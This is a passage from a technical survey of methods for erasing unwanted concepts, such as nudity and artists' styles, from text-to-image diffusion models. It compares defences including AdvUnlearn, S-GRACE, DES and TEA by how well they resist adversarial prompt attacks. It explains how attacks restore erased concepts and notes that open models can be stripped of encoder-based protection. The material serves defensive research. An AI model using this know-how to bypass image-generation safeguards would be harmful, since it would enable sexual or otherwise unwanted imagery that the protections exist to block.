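As an example with single numbers, let the original weight be 2 and the embedding of "church" be 1, so the original output is 2. If the destination is 0 and λ₂ = 0.1, with no concepts to preserve, UCE changes the weight to 2 × 0.1/1.1 = 0.18, so the output for "church" is also 0.18. With this new weight, an embedding of 11 would still produce the original output of 2. With λ = 0.001, the formula gives c′ = 10.7 and an output of 1.94. With λ = 0.1, it gives c′ = 2.7 and an output of 0.50.

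RECE then erases c′ the same way it erased the concept's name, derives a new c′ from the edited matrices, and repeats. The penalty λ‖c′‖² limits the damage by keeping c′ short. If c′ were zero, the two brackets in the formula for W would be identical and the edit would change nothing, so a shorter c′ generally means a smaller edit. This penalty pulls the embedding towards zero, whereas RACE keeps its perturbed embedding close to c.

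Gong and colleagues use three rounds with λ = 0.1 for explicit content, and one round with λ = 0.001 for an artist's style. They chose three rounds after generating a picture from each derived embedding. The first three still produced nudity and the later ones did not, so further rounds would only have harmed the model.

The next table gives their results for nudity. FID here compares each model's pictures with those of the original model, so the values are much lower than in the RACE tests. Times are for one RTX 3090 graphics card.

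| Method | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | FID | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 66.20% | 63.38% | 69.72% | 3.73 | 3,720 s |
| Kumari and colleagues' anchor-concept method | 65.49% | 60.56% | 25.35% | 7.87 | 1,400 s |
| UCE | 79.58% | 80.28% | 33.10% | 1.82 | 1.2 s |
| RECE | 65.49% | 64.79% | 13.38% | 2.82 | 3.4 s |

RECE's extra 2.2 seconds of computation made UCE considerably more robust and reduced image quality only slightly. But RECE did no better against the two white-box attacks than the anchor-concept method, which doesn't train on attacks. By the last round, the formula no longer produced an embedding that restored nudity, but UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded for about two thirds of its prompts.

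Much of this gap comes from how RECE searches for embeddings. Its formula solves for an embedding that reproduces the original keys and values, but other keys and values may also cause the rest of the U-Net, which RECE leaves unchanged, to generate the concept. The problem also has exactly one solution in each round, so RECE lacks the variety of perturbations that RACE gets from random starts.

RECE's results also depend on which images the model produces for the concept's name. Gong and colleagues generated 60 images with the original model from the prompt "nudity", and a detector found 89 exposed female body parts and one male. On the I2P test prompts, RECE reduced the female count from 204 to 8 but the male count only from 56 to 10. They conclude that the derived embedding inherits the word's bias. RACE's results for violence similarly depended on the chosen keyword.

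### Separating the search from the erasure

Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) argue in *STEREO* that repeated rounds of attack and defence have a built-in conflict, because the model has to resist a growing set of adversarial prompts while still drawing everything else well. They also argue that such training misses "blind spots" in the embedding space, where a stronger attack can still restore the erased concept.

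Their method uses adversarial training only to collect attacks. The first stage alternates between erasing the concept and attacking the erased model, using textual inversion, as CCE does, to find an embedding that restores the concept. It adds each of these adversarial embeddings to a set. The second stage goes back to the original model and erases the concept once, using the whole set. Side effects from the first stage therefore don't build up in the final weights, whereas side effects can build up over RACE's thousands of updates.

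The second stage builds on a way of combining several prompts in one noise prediction:

Φ̃(z_t, t) = Φ(z_t, t) + Σ_j η_j [Φ(z_t, t, c_j) − Φ(z_t, t)].

Each prompt c_j has its own weight η_j, which is positive for wanted concepts and negative for unwanted ones. STEREO uses these weights to steer the model towards an anchor concept and away from the adversarial embeddings. The anchor specifies what the model should draw instead, whereas ESD's target does not.

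The first stage finds embeddings that defeat its intermediate models. The final model comes from a separate fine-tuning run that starts again from the original model, so it may have weak points that none of the intermediate models had. Even so, *SuMa* confirms that STEREO withstands CCE. Srivatsan and colleagues report that STEREO largely preserves the model's other abilities, whereas *SuMa* finds that making the model robust this way lowers image quality.

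## Training the text encoder against perturbed embeddings

RACE trains the U-Net against perturbed embeddings, which makes the model more resistant to attack but worsens its images. Zhang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they first combined ESD with adversarial training. Their defence, AdvUnlearn, trains the text encoder instead of the U-Net and uses harmless prompts to protect image quality. S-GRACE, a defence by Yin and colleagues, also trains the text encoder, with a small fraction of the compute.

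### AdvUnlearn's objective

AdvUnlearn alternates between attacking the current model and updating its weights, as RACE does. Kim and colleagues perturb the text encoder's output, whereas AdvUnlearn usually attacks with a learned prefix, which the encoder still has to process. Each attack looks for the altered prompt c* that brings the trained model's predictions closest to the original model's predictions for the concept. The update then changes the weights θ to lower

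L_ESD(θ, c*) + γ E[ ‖Φ_θ(z_t, t, r) − Φ₀(z_t, t, r)‖² ].

The first term is the ESD loss at the altered prompt. The second is the retain term, which penalises any difference between the trained and original models' predictions for a harmless prompt r, such as "a photo of a bicycle". Φ_θ stands for the text encoder and the U-Net together, so θ can be the weights of either.

Suppose that for one entry of the latent, the original model predicts 0.4 for the bicycle prompt and the trained model predicts 0.7. With γ = 0.3, this difference adds 0.3 × 0.3² = 0.027 to the loss. In the earlier example, an embedding that restored churches added 0.36. An update that corrects the church prediction can therefore make the bicycle prediction somewhat worse and still lower the total loss. A higher γ increases the penalty for making the bicycle prediction worse.

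Zhang and colleagues train for 1,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.00001, with γ = 0.3 for nudity and 0.5 for styles and objects. They write the ESD loss with c* in place of c throughout. Taken literally, this means the frozen original network also receives the altered prompt, a setup that gave Kim and colleagues worse pictures.

### Five experiments on one concept

Zhang and colleagues arrived at this design through experiments on nudity. They attacked each model with UnlearnDiffAtk and computed FID on 10,000 everyday captions.

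| Trained part | Attack during training | Retain set | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| U-Net (plain ESD) | No | No | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| U-Net | Yes | No | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| U-Net | Yes | Yes | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| Text encoder | No | No | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| Text encoder | Yes | Yes | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Adding the attack to ESD's training of the U-Net lowered the ASR by 30 points and raised the FID by 8.30. The two models differ only in the attack, so this comparison measures the effect of adversarial training. The exact size of the drop in ASR is slightly uncertain, because the model that scored 43.48% may have been tested on a slightly different set of prompts. That score does not correspond to a whole number of pictures out of 142, the usual number of test prompts for nudity, while all the other scores in the table do.

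The retain set, which protected the harmless prompts, recovered 6.60 of the 8.30 points of FID but raised the ASR by 21 points, cancelling most of the benefit of training against the attack. The resulting U-Net had an ASR only 8 points lower than plain ESD's and a slightly worse FID.

Zhang and colleagues then kept the attack and the retain set but trained the text encoder instead of the U-Net. The ASR fell from 64.79% to 21.13%, and the FID improved slightly. This is their main evidence for choosing the text encoder. But the comparison may favour the text encoder, because they tested different retain sets and values of γ on it, and the U-Net might have done better with settings chosen for it.

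Plain ESD on the text encoder gave the lowest ASR in the table, but its FID of 59.10 means the model had become much worse at generating images in general. Every prompt passes through the text encoder, so a change made for one concept can easily affect all the others. This model was trained without the attack or the retain set, so comparing it with the final model does not separate their effects. The missing experiment, a text encoder trained with the retain set but without the attack, would show how much of the final model's robustness comes from adversarial training and how much from training the encoder.

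FID also understates how much the training degraded the final model. The final model's CLIP score was 0.290, compared with 0.302 for plain ESD and 0.311 for the original, so its pictures matched their prompts less well than ESD's.

AdvUnlearn did better with styles and objects. It lowered the ASR to 2% for Van Gogh, 6% for churches and 14% for parachutes, compared with 36%, 60% and 58% for ESD, and its FID was better than ESD's for all three. After Zhang and colleagues erased "garbage truck", the encoder still kept the rest of the description, so the prompt "garbage truck in a parking lot" produced a parking lot without the truck.

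### Choosing the retain prompts

The retain set consists of 243 prompts of the form "a photo of [object class]". Zhang and colleagues took the classes from ImageNet or from COCO, another large collection of labelled pictures, and used a large language model such as GPT-4 to remove unsuitable prompts. For nudity, these were prompts likely to produce sensitive pictures, for example because they mention attractive clothing or particular body parts. For an object, they were prompts likely to produce that object or a synonym of it. Each training update uses five of the remaining prompts, drawn at random.

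The prompts in the retain set are meant to preserve the model's general abilities, not just its ability to generate the objects they name. Zhang and colleagues' test prompts included "Picasso" and "cassette player", neither of which is in the retain set.

To test the choice of prompts, they trained text encoders with four retain sets of equal size.

| Source of classes | Language-model filter | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
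|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No | 51.41% | 19.09 | 0.301 |
| ImageNet | Yes | 45.07% | 19.10 | 0.299 |
| COCO | No | 38.03% | 18.85 | 0.293 |
| COCO | Yes | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |

The FIDs differ by less than half a point, but the highest ASR is more than twice the lowest. Filtering matters because the retain term and the ESD term conflict on prompts related to nudity. The retain term preserves the original response to these prompts, and an attacker may be able to use whatever it preserves. The difference between ImageNet and COCO is harder to explain, and Zhang and colleagues offer no reason for it.

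The CLIP score falls along with the ASR in this table, so the model may be more robust partly because it follows prompts less closely. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.7 also moved both in the same direction, increasing the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300 and the ASR from 13.18% to 36.63%. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.3 as a compromise.

### The case for the text encoder

One argument for training the text encoder is that it has fewer parameters than the U-Net, so Zhang and colleagues expect training to converge faster. But AdvUnlearn saves less compute than the difference in size suggests. Its loss compares the U-Net's noise predictions, so every gradient has to pass through the whole U-Net before it reaches the encoder.

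Zhang and colleagues also cite research which found that the parts of a diffusion model responsible for visual content are in the text encoder, and that editing the encoder's shallow layers was enough to control what the model generated. If the same applied to erasure under attack, training the first few layers should make the model robust.

They tested this by training only the first N layers of the encoder and varying N. For nudity, a few layers were not enough. The ASR kept falling as they trained more layers, while the CLIP score declined slightly. For objects and styles, training the first layer alone gave satisfactory results. The localisation argument therefore holds for a concept like "church" but not for nudity. One possible reason is that only a few words name a church, so an early layer can block them, while many combinations of harmless words can suggest nudity, and the encoder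 combines words across all its layers.

The encoder should also be a good place for a defence because attacks through typed text, learned token embeddings and prefix vectors all have to pass through it before they reach the U-Net. If the encoder gave a harmless output for every possible input, none of these attacks could succeed, even though the U-Net might still be able to generate churches.

However, like Receler's erasers, a trained encoder does little to protect an open model. AdvUnlearn does not change the U-Net, so anyone with the weights can put the public CLIP encoder back or bypass the encoder by perturbing the text embedding directly.

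Later work also weakens the claim that the U-Net is the wrong part to train. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained only the U-Net and used no retain set. For nudity, their model had an ASR of 8.45% under UnlearnDiffAtk and an FID of 17.43, both better than the results for AdvUnlearn's text-encoder version. Their table pairs the ASR of AdvUnlearn's U-Net version, 64.79%, with the FID of its text-encoder version, so it does not show how AEGIS compares with either version.

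AEGIS keeps the attack on the trained model but changes the ESD target. In place of the concept's name c, the target uses a learned embedding c′, which AEGIS optimises to lower

‖Φ₀(z_t, t, c′) − Φ_θ(z_t, t, c)‖² + ‖Φ₀(z_t, t, c′) − Φ₀(z_t, t, c)‖².

The original network's output for c′ thus stays close to both its output for the concept's name and the erased network's current output. Li and colleagues argue that a single word such as "nudity" may lie far from the centre of its concept, so steering away from that word leaves related ones intact. They intend c′ to be closer to the centre.

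To protect other concepts, AEGIS limits how far the weights move from their original values. When an erasure update would move them further away, AEGIS removes part of the update's component that points away from those values. It removes little of this component early in training and more later, so the restriction does not block the erasure at the start.

Most of the gain comes from the new target. Without it, AEGIS had an ASR of 52.11%. Replacing the weight restriction with a COCO retain set made much less difference and gave an ASR of 9.93% and an FID of 18.15. Li and colleagues argue that a small retain set cannot represent everything the original model learned and may reteach the model traces of the erased concept. The damage seems modest in their comparison, since the ASRs differ by only two pictures out of 142.

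The U-Net's poor result in AdvUnlearn may therefore have been due more to the training objective than to the U-Net itself. But the ranking of AdvUnlearn and AEGIS varies by concept. For Van Gogh, AdvUnlearn's text encoder had an ASR of 2% and AEGIS had 12%. For churches, both had 6%, and AdvUnlearn had the better FID. Training a text encoder towards AEGIS's target would help separate the effect of the target from the effect of which component is trained.

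### How AdvUnlearn's attack affects the result

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of changing the prompt during training. Putting a learned vector in front of the prompt gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 21.13%. Replacing the concept's prompt with a learned one gave 36.63%, and adding a perturbation to the prompt's token embeddings gave 45.07%. FID was nearly the same for all three. The additive version most resembles a perturbation inside an epsilon ball, although it acts on the encoder's input and has no stated radius.

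A prefix may work better for training because it changes the encoder's output at every later position. UnlearnDiffAtk, the attack used in the test, also adds its tokens to the front of the prompt, so part of the advantage may come from training on the same kind of change.

The 30-step search takes up most of the training time. Zhang and colleagues also tried the fast variant, which takes a single FGSM step.

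| Steps per search | Time per update | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 78.57 s | 21.13% | 19.34 |
| 1 | 12.13 s | 28.87% | 19.92 |

Over 1,000 updates, this reduces training from about 22 hours to 3.4 hours on one RTX A6000 graphics card. In each update, the 29 extra search steps take 66.44 seconds, or about 2.3 seconds each. With only one step, the search takes about 2.3 seconds and everything else takes nearly 10, so making the search faster would save little.

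The fast variant was almost as robust as the full one, with 41 of 142 attacks succeeding against it compared with 30 against the full variant. This is surprising if the fast variant also uses a step size of 0.001, because one step that small from a random start leaves the prefix almost random. Most of the robustness would then come from training on nearly random prefixes, and searching for the worst prefix would add only a little.

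The steps may also accumulate across updates. The *AdvUnlearn* documentation for eval-learn, a toolkit that includes the method, gives "latest" as the attack's default starting point, so each search presumably continues from the previous perturbation. Zhang and colleagues' published algorithm instead draws a new random vector every time. AEGIS also carries its perturbation forward, taking one step of 0.001 per update. Over 1,000 updates, such a search can move a long way and adjust to the model as it changes.

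### S-GRACE's attack and erasure loss

S-GRACE trains the text encoder with much less computation by leaving the U-Net out of the weight updates. Its attack still uses the U-Net and the λ-weighted semantic term, which keeps the altered prompt close to the concept's meaning.

Yin and colleagues found that this semantic term raised the average CLIP score of the single-sample search on their partly erased models from 23.79 to 24.73, almost as high as with ten samples. The score favours the term, because the term optimises similarity inside one CLIP model and the score measures similarity with another. The term raised the pictures' average similarity to those from the most thorough search only from 0.606 to 0.614.

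Each round of S-GRACE produces eight adversarial embeddings and then updates the encoder 50 times. Let T be the original text encoder, T_θ the one in training, c_tar the concept's name, c_adv an adversarial embedding and c_anc a harmless anchor prompt. The erasure loss averages

[1 + sim(T(c_tar), T_θ(c_adv))] + α [1 − sim(T(c_adv), T_θ(c_adv))]

over the adversarial embeddings, and adds β times the average of

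‖T(c_anc) − T_θ(c_anc)‖²

over 16 anchor prompts. As in the attack, sim is the cosine of the angle between two outputs. Yin and colleagues set both α and β to 1.2.

The first bracket moves the encoder's output for an adversarial embedding away from the original meaning of "church". The second keeps that output close to what the original encoder produced for the same embedding. Together they move the embedding to a surrogate, a related concept that replaces the erased one. The anchor term keeps the outputs for the harmless prompts unchanged. Yin and colleagues get these prompts by asking GPT-4 for keywords that often appear with the concept but are unrelated to it.

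The two brackets pull against each other, because the semantic term has already made the adversarial embedding similar to the concept. If the encoder could produce any output direction, and u and v are the original output directions for the concept's name and the adversarial embedding, both of length one, the sum of the brackets would be lowest for

w = (αv − u) / ‖αv − u‖.

If u and v have a similarity of 0.8 and α = 1.2, the new output w has a similarity of −0.06 to the concept and 0.55 to the old output for the adversarial embedding. The concept is gone, but some related content remains. If u and v have a similarity of 0.95, w still has a similarity of 0.35 to the concept. If u and v are identical, w equals u, and the two brackets together favour leaving the concept unchanged. The loss therefore works best when the adversarial embedding resembles the concept without matching it too closely.

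The loss never includes the trained encoder's output for the concept's plain name, so erasing the concept from ordinary requests depends on generalisation. This worked well for nudity, which only 2.11% of ordinary test prompts produced.

### S-GRACE's cost and ablations

S-GRACE's four rounds take four minutes, compared with 19.5 hours for AdvUnlearn. The attacks take 1.2 minutes and produce 32 adversarial embeddings, at about 2.3 seconds each. The weight updates take the other 2.8 minutes. They are fast because the erasure loss compares the outputs of two text encoders directly, without computing noise predictions.

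Yin and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time. The table shows their results for nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk. They multiply CLIP scores by 100 and compute FID on 30,000 captions, so neither column can be compared with Zhang and colleagues' figures.

| Version | ASR | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 12.68% | 29.44 | 15.01 |
| No semantic term (λ = 0) | 73.94% | 31.23 | 13.36 |
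| Stronger semantic term (λ = 0.5) | 37.32% | 30.97 | 11.98 |
| No surrogate term (α = 0) | 0.00% | 16.04 | 91.12 |
| No anchor term (β = 0) | 0.00% | 16.70 | 87.27 |
| 16 embeddings per round | 11.97% | 29.21 | 15.96 |
| Anchors from Llama-3 | 23.94% | 29.37 | 15.26 |

Without the semantic term, the trained encoder was about as vulnerable as plain ESD. Its CLIP score was almost the same as the original model's 31.34, which suggests that training had little effect on the model's output for either nudity or other prompts. Training the text encoder is therefore not enough to make a model robust, and the quality of the attack used in training matters a great deal.

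The result for λ = 0.5 fits the calculation with u and v. A strong semantic term makes the adversarial embedding more similar to the concept, and the erasure loss then changes it less. The better CLIP score is also consistent with a smaller change to the encoder. The ablation does not distinguish this explanation from Yin and colleagues' own, which is that the embeddings get worse.

Removing either the surrogate term or the anchor term lowered the ASR to zero but severely degraded the images. The CLIP score fell to about half its original value, and FID rose to around 90. Without the surrogate term, the best output for every adversarial embedding is −u, the opposite of the concept, which may not correspond to any sensible text. Without the anchor term, nothing in the loss protects other prompts. As Yin and colleagues point out, a model that cannot generate coherent images is trivially robust.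 Plain ESD on the text encoder had the same problem, with an ASR of 3.52% and an FID of 59.10.

The choice of anchors mattered more than the number of adversarial embeddings. Getting the anchors from the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct instead of GPT-4 nearly doubled the attack success rate (ASR), while doubling the number of embeddings prevented only one more successful attack. Robustness in both AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE therefore depends heavily on harmless prompts that a language model selected or wrote.

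S-GRACE also depends on the attack finding the concept. For churches and Van Gogh, most of the concept had disappeared after two rounds, so later searches had little left to find. For violence and illegal activity, the embeddings missed the concept in every round, and UnlearnDiffAtk later restored violence for 37.62% of its prompts and illegal activity for 73.47%.

### Moving the trained encoder to another model

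Several diffusion models use the same text encoder, so a developer could train it once and install it in all of them. Zhang and colleagues put the encoder they had trained on Stable Diffusion v1.4 into Stable Diffusion v1.5 and two customised models, DreamShaper and Protogen, without further training. Yin and colleagues repeated the test with S-GRACE. The table gives the ASR for nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk.

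| Model | Original encoder | AdvUnlearn's encoder | S-GRACE's encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 100% | 21.13% | 12.68% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% | 22.70% |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% | 43.97% |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% | 23.24% |

The protection carried over almost completely to v1.5, which is very similar to v1.4, but only partly to the customised models. Their U-Nets were trained differently, so a text embedding that was harmless for v1.4 may not be harmless for them. AdvUnlearn's encoder also raised FID more in these models, by 4.39 in DreamShaper and 3.84 in Protogen, compared with 2.41 in v1.5.

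S-GRACE's results are harder to interpret. Its encoder worsened FID from 14.05 to 15.01 on v1.4 but improved it from 13.90 to 12.27 on v1.5. The two models are so similar that the same encoder should have about the same effect on both, so Yin and colleagues may have transferred a version trained with different settings.

A model with a different text encoder needs its own training. Li and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion v2.1, for example, uses OpenCLIP. SDXL uses two encoders, and Yin and colleagues trained only CLIP-L/14, the one it shares with v1.4. On 4,703 ordinary prompts, this reduced the share of pictures showing nudity from 11.33% to 5.42%, while ESD reduced it to 10.27%. Yin and colleagues did not test this model against attacks. SDXL's second encoder, CLIP-bigG/14, was unchanged and still passed its own representation of the prompt to the U-Net. Yin and colleagues leave open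 whether training both encoders would work better.

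## Text-encoder defences that do not search for embedding perturbations

AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE use part of their training to search for embeddings that bring back an erased concept. Other researchers train the text encoder on ordinary written prompts, or on prompts with small typing changes, without the gradient search through the U-Net. This makes training much faster, but an encoder trained only on readable prompts may still fail against optimised ones.

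### Mapping one embedding to another

The simplest approach is to make the encoder treat the name of an unwanted concept like that of a neutral one. With "Van Gogh" as the unwanted concept and "art" as the neutral one, the loss that Bui gives for this is

‖T_θ("Van Gogh") − T_θ("art")‖² + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where T_θ is the encoder in training and θ₀ its original weights. The first term brings the two outputs together, and the second keeps the weights close to their original values. Both outputs come from the encoder in training, so moving "art" to "Van Gogh" would satisfy the first term just as well.

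This loss corrects the encoder's response to a single prompt. Suppose an encoder scores how strongly a prompt indicates a church as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ stands for the word "church", x₂ stands for the phrase "building with a steeple", and both weights start at 1. Mapping "church" to a fixed target of 0 with λ = 0.1 lowers w₁ to 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.09 but leaves w₂ at 1, so the phrase still scores 1. Perturbing the input for "church" from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5) raises its score from 0.09 to 0.59. In a real encoder, prompts share weights, so the change will spread to some related prompts, but the loss does not control how far.

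Bui rejects the approach because, as with AdvUnlearn, anyone with an open model can put the original encoder back. This objection applies to every defence in this section.

### DES

Ahn and Jung (2025), in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, extend the mapping from one prompt to thousands. Their method, Distorting Embedding Space (DES), uses 6,911 pairs of unsafe and safe prompts. Before training, it computes a target for each unsafe prompt. It searches all the safe embeddings for the one with the lowest cosine similarity to the unsafe embedding, and then subtracts the direction of the concept's own embedding n:

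t = s* − α n/‖n‖.

Here s* is the selected safe embedding and α sets the size of the subtraction. Ahn and Jung added this step because even the selected embeddings had a positive similarity to n. For example, if n points along (0, 1) and s* is (2, 0.5), α = 1 gives t = (2, −0.5), and the similarity to n falls from 0.24 to −0.24. Too large an α would move the target outside the region of embeddings that the model learned to use.

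Ahn and Jung choose the least similar safe embedding because they assume that a larger move makes the model more robust. This may damage other concepts, as mapping a concept to an unrelated one did in Bui's experiments on the U-Net. In those experiments, mapping a concept to another member of the same class worked well for both erasure and preservation.

Training combines three losses. Let u′, s′ and n′ be the trained encoder's outputs for an unsafe prompt, a safe prompt and the concept's name, s the original output for the safe prompt, and e the original output for an empty prompt. Then, averaging over a batch of prompts where needed,

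- the unsafe loss is L_u = 1 − sim(u′, t),
- the safe loss is L_s = [1 − sim(s′, s)] + [1 − sim(s′ + α n/‖n‖, s)],
- the neutralisation loss is L_n = 1 − sim(n′, e),

and the total is λL_s + (1 − λ)(L_u + L_n), with λ = 0.3.

The second bracket of the safe loss is meant to protect clearly safe prompts more than ambiguous ones, and it is larger for embeddings that have little in common with n. But it doesn't necessarily pull an embedding back to its original position. It is zero when s′ + α n/‖n‖ points in the same direction as s, which requires s′ to lie further from n than s does. For example, with s = (1, 0), n along (0, 1) and α = 0.5, the whole safe loss is lowest when s′ points about 13 degrees away from s, if the length of s′ stays at 1. The loss therefore also pushes harmless prompts away from the concept, so it doesn't preserve their embeddings exactly.

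All three losses use cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of embeddings. *SafeText* (2025), which presents another text-encoder defence, reports that the harmfulness of an image depends more on the direction of the prompt's embedding than on its length, while image quality for safe prompts depends on both. Cosine similarity therefore suits the unsafe loss better than the safe loss.

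The neutralisation loss is a direct mapping with the empty prompt as its target. Ahn and Jung include it to counter attacks such as Ring-A-Bell, which extract a vector for the concept from a text encoder and look for prompts with similar embeddings. However, an attacker can extract the vector from the public CLIP encoder instead, so the unsafe loss has to provide most of the protection against the resulting prompts.

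Training CLIP-L/14 takes 90 seconds. T5-XXL, a much larger encoder used in FLUX.1, took 160 minutes per epoch because it did not fit into the graphics card's memory, so the usual two epochs would take more than five hours.

The table gives Ahn and Jung's attack success rates for four published collections of attack prompts. SneakyPrompt finds its prompts by reinforcement learning.

| Model | SneakyPrompt | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | Average |
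|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 45.16% | 73.93% | 98.13% | 94.93% | 78.04% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 with DES | 0.00% | 0.40% | 0.93% | 0.74% | 0.52% |
| FLUX.1 | 37.10% | 36.40% | 88.79% | 63.24% | 56.38% |
| FLUX.1 with DES | 8.06% | 6.60% | 11.21% | 9.56% | 8.86% |

The paper's abstract gives 9.47% for FLUX.1 instead of 8.86%, without explaining the difference. Ahn and Jung note that FLUX.1 is harder to protect because it has more than one text encoder. They train each encoder separately.

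Ahn and Jung suggest that training on readable prompts helps against prompts that look like gibberish because both kinds occupy the same part of the embedding space. They found that adversarial prompts had a positive similarity to the concept's embedding before training and a negative one afterwards, although none of these prompts were in the training data. This supports their explanation for existing attack prompts, but an attacker can also use the trained encoder to search for new ones. When they ran white-box attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with DES, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 18.31% of cases and CCE in 5.76%, compared with an average of 0.52% for the published prompts.

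### Side effects on harmless prompts

DES did little damage to the usual quality scores. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, FID improved from 16.57 to 15.44 and the CLIP score fell from 26.46 to 25.52. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested DES with TIFA, a benchmark that uses questions about each picture to check whether it contains the requested objects, numbers, colours and relationships. The score fell 6.2%, from 76.3 for the original model to 71.6, and it fell 13.0% for prompts about food. AdvUnlearn scored lower still, at 63.1.

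Yousaf and colleagues attribute the damage to preservation losses that compare each safe prompt only with its own original embedding. Suppose the embeddings of "two dogs" and "three dogs" are 10 degrees apart and each moves 5 degrees towards the other. Each still has a similarity of 0.996 to its original, so the loss is only 0.004 per prompt. But the two embeddings now point in the same direction, so the denoising network may no longer draw the right number of dogs.

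To measure this effect, they scale every embedding z to length one and compute the spread

S = (1/B) Σ_i ‖z_i − z̄‖²,

where B is the number of prompts and z̄ the average embedding. DES reduced the spread to 0.80 times its original value, and to 0.68 times for food prompts. Across the categories of TIFA prompts, less spread went with a larger drop in the score, with a correlation of −0.86.

Yousaf and colleagues' defence, SAGE, provides better evidence that the lost spread caused the damage than a correlation across a few categories does. It adds two terms to DES: one penalises any loss of spread, and the other preserves the similarities between each prompt and its nearest neighbours. The TIFA score rose to 75.4, almost the original level, while the average attack success rate was 1.2%, so much of the damage was avoidable without giving up the protection.

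### TEA

DES maps each unsafe prompt to a precomputed target. *TEA* (Text Encoder Alignment; Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the encoder to make prompts containing the concept to be erased indistinguishable from similar prompts without it. If the concept is churches, a training pair might be "a church by a lake" and the anchor prompt "a farmhouse by a lake".

A small second network, called the discriminator, receives one vector at a time from the encoder's output and estimates the probability D that the vector comes from a concept prompt. The discriminator and the encoder take turns to train:

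1. The encoder processes both prompts in a pair.
2. The discriminator's weights change to bring D closer to 1 for vectors from the concept prompt and closer to 0 for vectors from the anchor.
3. The encoder's weights change to lower D for the concept prompt, while keeping the anchor's vectors close to their original directions.

The encoder's loss is λ_adv L_adv + λ_pres L_pres, where

L_adv = average of −log(1 − D(h)) over the concept prompt's vectors h,

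L_pres = average of 1 − sim(h_new, h_old) over the anchor's vectors.

If the discriminator assigns a probability of 0.9 to a vector from "a church by a lake", that vector adds −log 0.1 = 2.30 to L_adv. At 0.5, which is no better than chance, it adds 0.69. This training is also adversarial, with the discriminator as the opponent, but neither network searches for a perturbation that restores the concept.

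The discriminator always receives anchor vectors from the current encoder. When Farashah and colleagues used vectors from the original encoder instead, the discriminator quickly became so accurate that its gradients were of little use for training the encoder.

To erase nudity, Farashah and colleagues had a language model write 50 concept prompts with five anchors each, which gives 250 pairs. Training runs through these pairs twice in batches of 32, which is only about 16 weight updates, and takes about 5 seconds on an A100 graphics card. They don't state which model they timed, but they compare the time with DES's 90 seconds, so the model is probably Stable Diffusion v1.4.

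The discriminator evaluates the vectors of all the words in a prompt, including words it shares with its paired prompt. In a causal encoder such as CLIP, the vector for "lake" in "a church by a lake" also carries information about the church. When Farashah and colleagues marked the concept's own words by hand and aligned only those, the success rate of MMA's attack prompts on Stable Diffusion v1.4 rose from 1.20% to 28.30%, and that of P4D's rose from 2.21% to 6.99%. Aligning only the concept's own words is therefore not enough, even with 250 pairs.

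They explain that the denoising network can still extract the concept from any position left out of the alignment. But TEA leaves out the padding, which in CLIP consists of end markers that also encode some of the prompt's meaning. The low success rates suggest that the padding vectors change along with the others, because all positions share the same weights.

### The concept-risk bound

Farashah and colleagues justify the two losses with an inequality. Let h(z) be the probability that the denoising network draws the concept when it receives the text embedding z. The risk R_c is the average of h over the embeddings of concept prompts, and R_a is its average over those of concept-free prompts. Then

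R_c ≤ R_a + ½ d,

d = 2 sup_f |Pr_a[f(z) = 1] − Pr_c[f(z) = 1]|.

Each f is a classifier that flags some embeddings, and Pr_a and Pr_c are the shares of concept-free and concept prompts that it flags. The supremum is the largest difference between these shares that any allowed classifier achieves, and it equals ½ d.

The proof uses the classifier "flag z if h(z) > t" for each threshold t between 0 and 1. The bound assumes that all these classifiers are allowed, so the shares of the two groups with h above t differ by at most ½ d. Each group's average of h is the integral of its share over t from 0 to 1, so the two averages also differ by at most ½ d.

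Suppose that concept-free prompts produce churches in 1% of pictures, and that the best classifier flags 30% of church prompts and 10% of concept-free ones. Church prompts can then produce churches in at most 1% + (30% − 10%) = 21% of pictures. TEA's preservation loss helps keep the first term small, since anchors that keep their original embeddings will still rarely produce churches. The adversarial loss L_adv is meant to reduce the second term by making church prompts harder to distinguish from concept-free ones.

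However, the bound applies to an average over prompts, while an attacker looks for the worst case. If 999 out of 1,000 equally likely church prompts never produced a church and one always did, R_c would be 0.1%, but an attacker would need only that one prompt. The bound also applies only to prompts drawn from the chosen distribution, which may give almost no probability to an optimised string of tokens.

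TEA does not cover every point in an epsilon ball around a text embedding. It leaves the denoising network unchanged, so h stays the same, whereas RACE changes h. An attacker who perturbs the encoder's output may therefore still reach the embeddings that produce churches under TEA.

Applying the bound to a trained model would also require knowing d. TEA's discriminator has only two layers and classifies one vector at a time, whereas the classifiers in the bound take whole text embeddings and must be able to reproduce every threshold on h. An encoder that defeats the discriminator could therefore still produce embeddings that a stronger classifier would separate. Farashah and colleagues prove that d is zero at an equilibrium of the training game, but they assume a discriminator of unlimited capacity and an encoder that can match the two distributions exactly while preserving the anchors.

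### Separability by layer

Farashah and colleagues estimated how separable the prompts remained in each layer of the Stable Diffusion v1.4 encoder. They averaged each prompt's vectors into one, trained a linear classifier on half the prompts to distinguish concept prompts from anchors, and measured its error rate ε on the other half. The score is

2(1 − 2ε),

which is 2 for perfect separation, 1 for an error rate of 25% and 0 for guessing. They averaged it over ten random splits.

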